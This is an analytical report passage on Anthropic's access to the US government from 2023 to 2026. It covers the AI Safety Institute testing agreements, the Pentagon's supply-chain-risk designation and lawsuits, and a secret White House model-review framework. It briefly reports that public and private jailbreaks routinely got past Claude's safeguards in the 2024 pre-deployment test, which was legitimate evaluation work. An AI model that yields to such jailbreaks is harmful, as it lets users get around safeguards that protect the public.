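*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Sales are a simpler explanation for most of that rise in value than Anthropic's presence at the 2023 meetings. Its annualized revenue grew sevenfold in nine months of 2025, while the White House's AI adviser was becoming one of its fiercest critics.

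## Anthropic's access to the US government after 2023

The capability of Anthropic's models best explains why governments invited the company in 2023, but the officials it dealt with that year were also sympathetic to it. The next three years help to separate the two explanations, because Biden's officials left in January 2025 and the administration that replaced them came to dislike Anthropic. If the company's access had depended on goodwill, it should have ended around then, whereas if it depended on the models, officials would have had to keep dealing with Anthropic even if they disliked it.

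### The testing agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would work with the companies to find ways to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

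The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST's announcement mentioned no minimum testing period and no power to delay a release. Even so, the agreements turned Bletchley's vague statement on testing into a working arrangement with two named companies. Britain had started slightly earlier, testing the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024.

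Google and Meta also built frontier models but signed no such agreement with the institute that year. A company therefore had to be willing to join the programme, as well as have an important model. Anthropic had been asking for outside testing since 2023.

### The first joint test of a Claude model

The first joint test published by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Institute staff had access to the model for a limited period and reported their findings to Anthropic before the release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the full report four weeks later.

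The testers asked the model questions with known answers, which another model usually graded. They also gave it software tools and a task, then let it work step by step until it succeeded or reached a limit on the number of steps. Scientists watched it work to judge its strengths and weaknesses, and machine learning experts tried to jailbreak it. For comparison, the institutes used the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these scores:

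| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine learning model (100% is the best that humans achieved) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are small. In the first row, Claude solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. NIST warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

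The American testers found that the model answered biology research questions about as well as the comparison models and, in most cases, much worse than human experts. When they gave it specialised biology software, it improved and sometimes beat the experts. Testing the model alone could therefore understate what a well-equipped user might do with it. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

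Publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers, who also used private jailbreaks, got past them routinely. The institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse. The result did not prove that the product was dangerous. Anthropic knew the result before the release and went ahead with it, as the agreement allowed.

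The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

### The institute under Trump

On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive reported that Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

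The AI Safety Institute's work changed less than the language used to describe it when it was renamed. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Two of those had been among the four areas in the Claude test. The centre would also look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. It stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Anthropic continued to give it access to models.

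Anthropic's practical access grew in the first year of an unfriendly administration, as the government was also becoming a customer. Federal contractors had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic won its first direct contract with the Defense Department and a place on the government's list of approved suppliers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

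### The former Biden officials

Anthropic hired former officials from the Biden administration. Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the AI Safety Institute, joined to work on socially beneficial uses of Claude. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, took charge of national security policy. Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's special adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company.

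Kelly's institute had tested Claude only months before she left for Anthropic, which raises the question of whether the tests favoured her future employer. The published results do not look like a favour, since they showed that well-known jailbreaks defeated Claude's safeguards. But a regulator with power over releases would need stricter rules about such moves than a voluntary testing programme did.

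The hires angered Trump's officials, who took them as a sign that Anthropic sided with the Democrats. Relations were poor by October 2025, when David Sacks publicly accused the company of regulatory capture. Amodei tried to repair them with meetings in Washington in December, but within weeks the company was in a much worse dispute with the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. They could not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs what the administration now calls the Department of War, told his staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion:

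- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk".
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

The label also stopped defence contractors from using Claude on their military contracts. Governments normally reserve such measures for hostile foreign organisations, and California Insider reported that no American company had received the label before.

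The department's reasons came mostly from a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the exchange made him doubt whether the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that the exchange was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

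According to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, Anthropic wanted assurances on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the government, citing national security, rejected any restrictions. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a human.

The military has a fair point that it should not depend on a tool whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. But customers usually respond to an unsuitable supplier by buying from someone else. Hegseth went further by cutting Anthropic off from other companies' defence work.

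### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued the Defense Department in March over its designation as a supply chain risk. The company said it could lose millions in government and private contracts, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation*. It had to file two cases because the department had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

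| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | District court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the government's measures while the case continued | 8 April: the court refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

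When it refused the pause, the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchases during a war, MeriTalk reported. Its September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. The law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt it or deny its use. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that a company can "manipulate" its product without any bad motive. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The judges did not find the lack of a kill switch decisive, because Anthropic shapes each new version and the military cannot use old ones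 forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions and put them in a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Her worry is hard to dismiss, since the majority's reading could cover almost any supplier that updates its software and limits how customers use it.

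The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which matters more for the question of goodwill. Lin found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising them (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the company's support for AI regulation played no part.

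There is evidence for both accounts. Hegseth wanted the "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts generally, so the demand was not aimed at Anthropic alone. But OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, and said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If that is accurate, Anthropic and the Pentagon could probably have agreed on wording. A disagreement over terms explains why Anthropic lost the contract, but hostility towards the company better explains why the penalty was so severe.

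Lin's ruling did little to help Anthropic in practice. Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, and a D.C. Circuit panel then upheld the separate designation under the 2018 law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The panel had called any error over notice harmless because Anthropic got a chance to respond afterwards and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

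The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Mythos and the White House

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, while both cases were under way. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so the company limited it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Later that month, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, Amodei discussed the model with senior officials at the White House, including Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The meeting is strong evidence that Anthropic's access did not depend on officials' approval, since they needed to understand a model that could affect the security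 of much of the world's software.

In June the White House ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting foreign people, companies or governments use its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it considered them too powerful for foreigners. *'Baffling'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the order effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security with the government's help. The same month, Hegseth, who considered Claude too unreliable for American soldiers, refused to reconsider the supply chain designation.

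Trump was pleased with how quickly Amodei responded to the order. Asked in an Axios interview whether Anthropic was a national security threat, he said, "Well, not now. But a week ago, maybe." He added that a competitor that partly owned Anthropic had reported it, according to PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026). Amazon and Google both compete with Anthropic and own part of it.

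Two people told CNBC that by July the administration was also deciding which organisations could use the most capable models before their general release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed approval for their partner lists. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. Although Anthropic had more contact with the White House than in 2023, it had less freedom to run its business.

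The company's commercial position hardly suffered. Later in July, *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, also by Constantin, described it as isolated in most arguments over AI policy but still the world's most valuable start-up.

### The secret review framework

Trump had put the review of new models on a more formal footing with an executive order on 2 June. He had postponed an earlier signing less than two weeks before, worried that a similar policy would cost America its technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a framework. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes how it should work:

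1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking abilities, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

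The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and codebreaking, decides which models qualify. The order rules out turning the process into a compulsory licence. Companies were already submitting models during the summer. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in late June the White House was pressing Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting theirs.

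On 4 August officials showed the framework to selected companies at the White House. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and outsiders know about it mainly from leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are both state of the art and a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release. During the review the government would keep the model in a secure environment, log who used it and limit access even for the developer's staff.

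That last condition could matter a good deal, because a laboratory can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and most earlier proposals barely addressed that period. But the 30 days come near the end of development, so the framework would restrict internal use only after much of it had happened.

The review is also narrower and less open than the testing of 2024. The tests named in the order concern hacking, while the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also covered biology, AI development and safeguards. The institutes published their scores, so anyone could see that Claude's safeguards were weak. Under the new framework, the public may not even learn which models the government has examined.

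### The smaller developers' complaint

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework exempts open models. The exemption lets companies release these models without waiting a month, but some of those companies told Nolan that customers might come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and they were unsure whether they could submit their own even if they wanted to. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly absent from the August preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published.

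The exemption will become a handicap for smaller developers if banks and government agencies start asking suppliers for a model that has passed the review. By the autumn, nobody had shown that they were doing so. The secrecy of the rules is a more immediate problem, because a company that has not seen them cannot plan for them or tell customers how its model compares. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected on public-interest grounds, writing that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

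The exemption also means that the government's plan doesn't cover the strongest Chinese models, whose developers publish the weights, even though these are among the models that most worry US officials.

### The guest lists of 2023 and 2026

All four companies from the White House meeting of May 2023 were back on 4 August 2026.

| | 4 May 2023 | 4 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller companies |
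| Invited representatives | Chief executives | Staff |
| Host | Vice President Kamala Harris | Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Subject | The risks of AI and what companies should do about them | A procedure for reviewing particular models |
| Official record | A published summary naming the people present | None published |

The Information reported who the host was and that staff had been invited. The later meeting was more practical than the first, and its organisers chose a broader group. Officials now wanted Meta, which the White House had left out in 2023, to be in the programme. Nvidia makes the chips that most of the others use to train their models.

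Anthropic's presence at the 2023 meetings needed explaining. By 2026 it would have been strange to leave the company out of a framework for reviewing the most capable models, even though it was suing the government and the Pentagon still called it a security risk. Anthropic made some of those models, and the framework could not work without it. Trump's warmer remarks in June may have made it easier to invite Anthropic, but the government also invited OpenAI, Google and Meta, and had similar reasons to want each of them.

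A lack of goodwill did not stop officials from meeting Anthropic or wanting to test its models, but it probably contributed to the company's loss of Pentagon business. There is also no sign that access gave Anthropic much control over the framework. The company had spent three years asking for published safety standards and compulsory tests, but the government offered a secret procedure that developers could decline.

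### The autumn of 2026

In September, Trump had a private dinner with Amodei, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei was calling for industry safeguards that Trump had rejected. The chief executive of a small start-up would not have had a private dinner with a president who disagreed with him. The dinner did not end the Pentagon case.

Anthropic's access did not protect it from other agencies either. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. It was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic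 said the investigation could prove costly and might force it to change how it designs its models.
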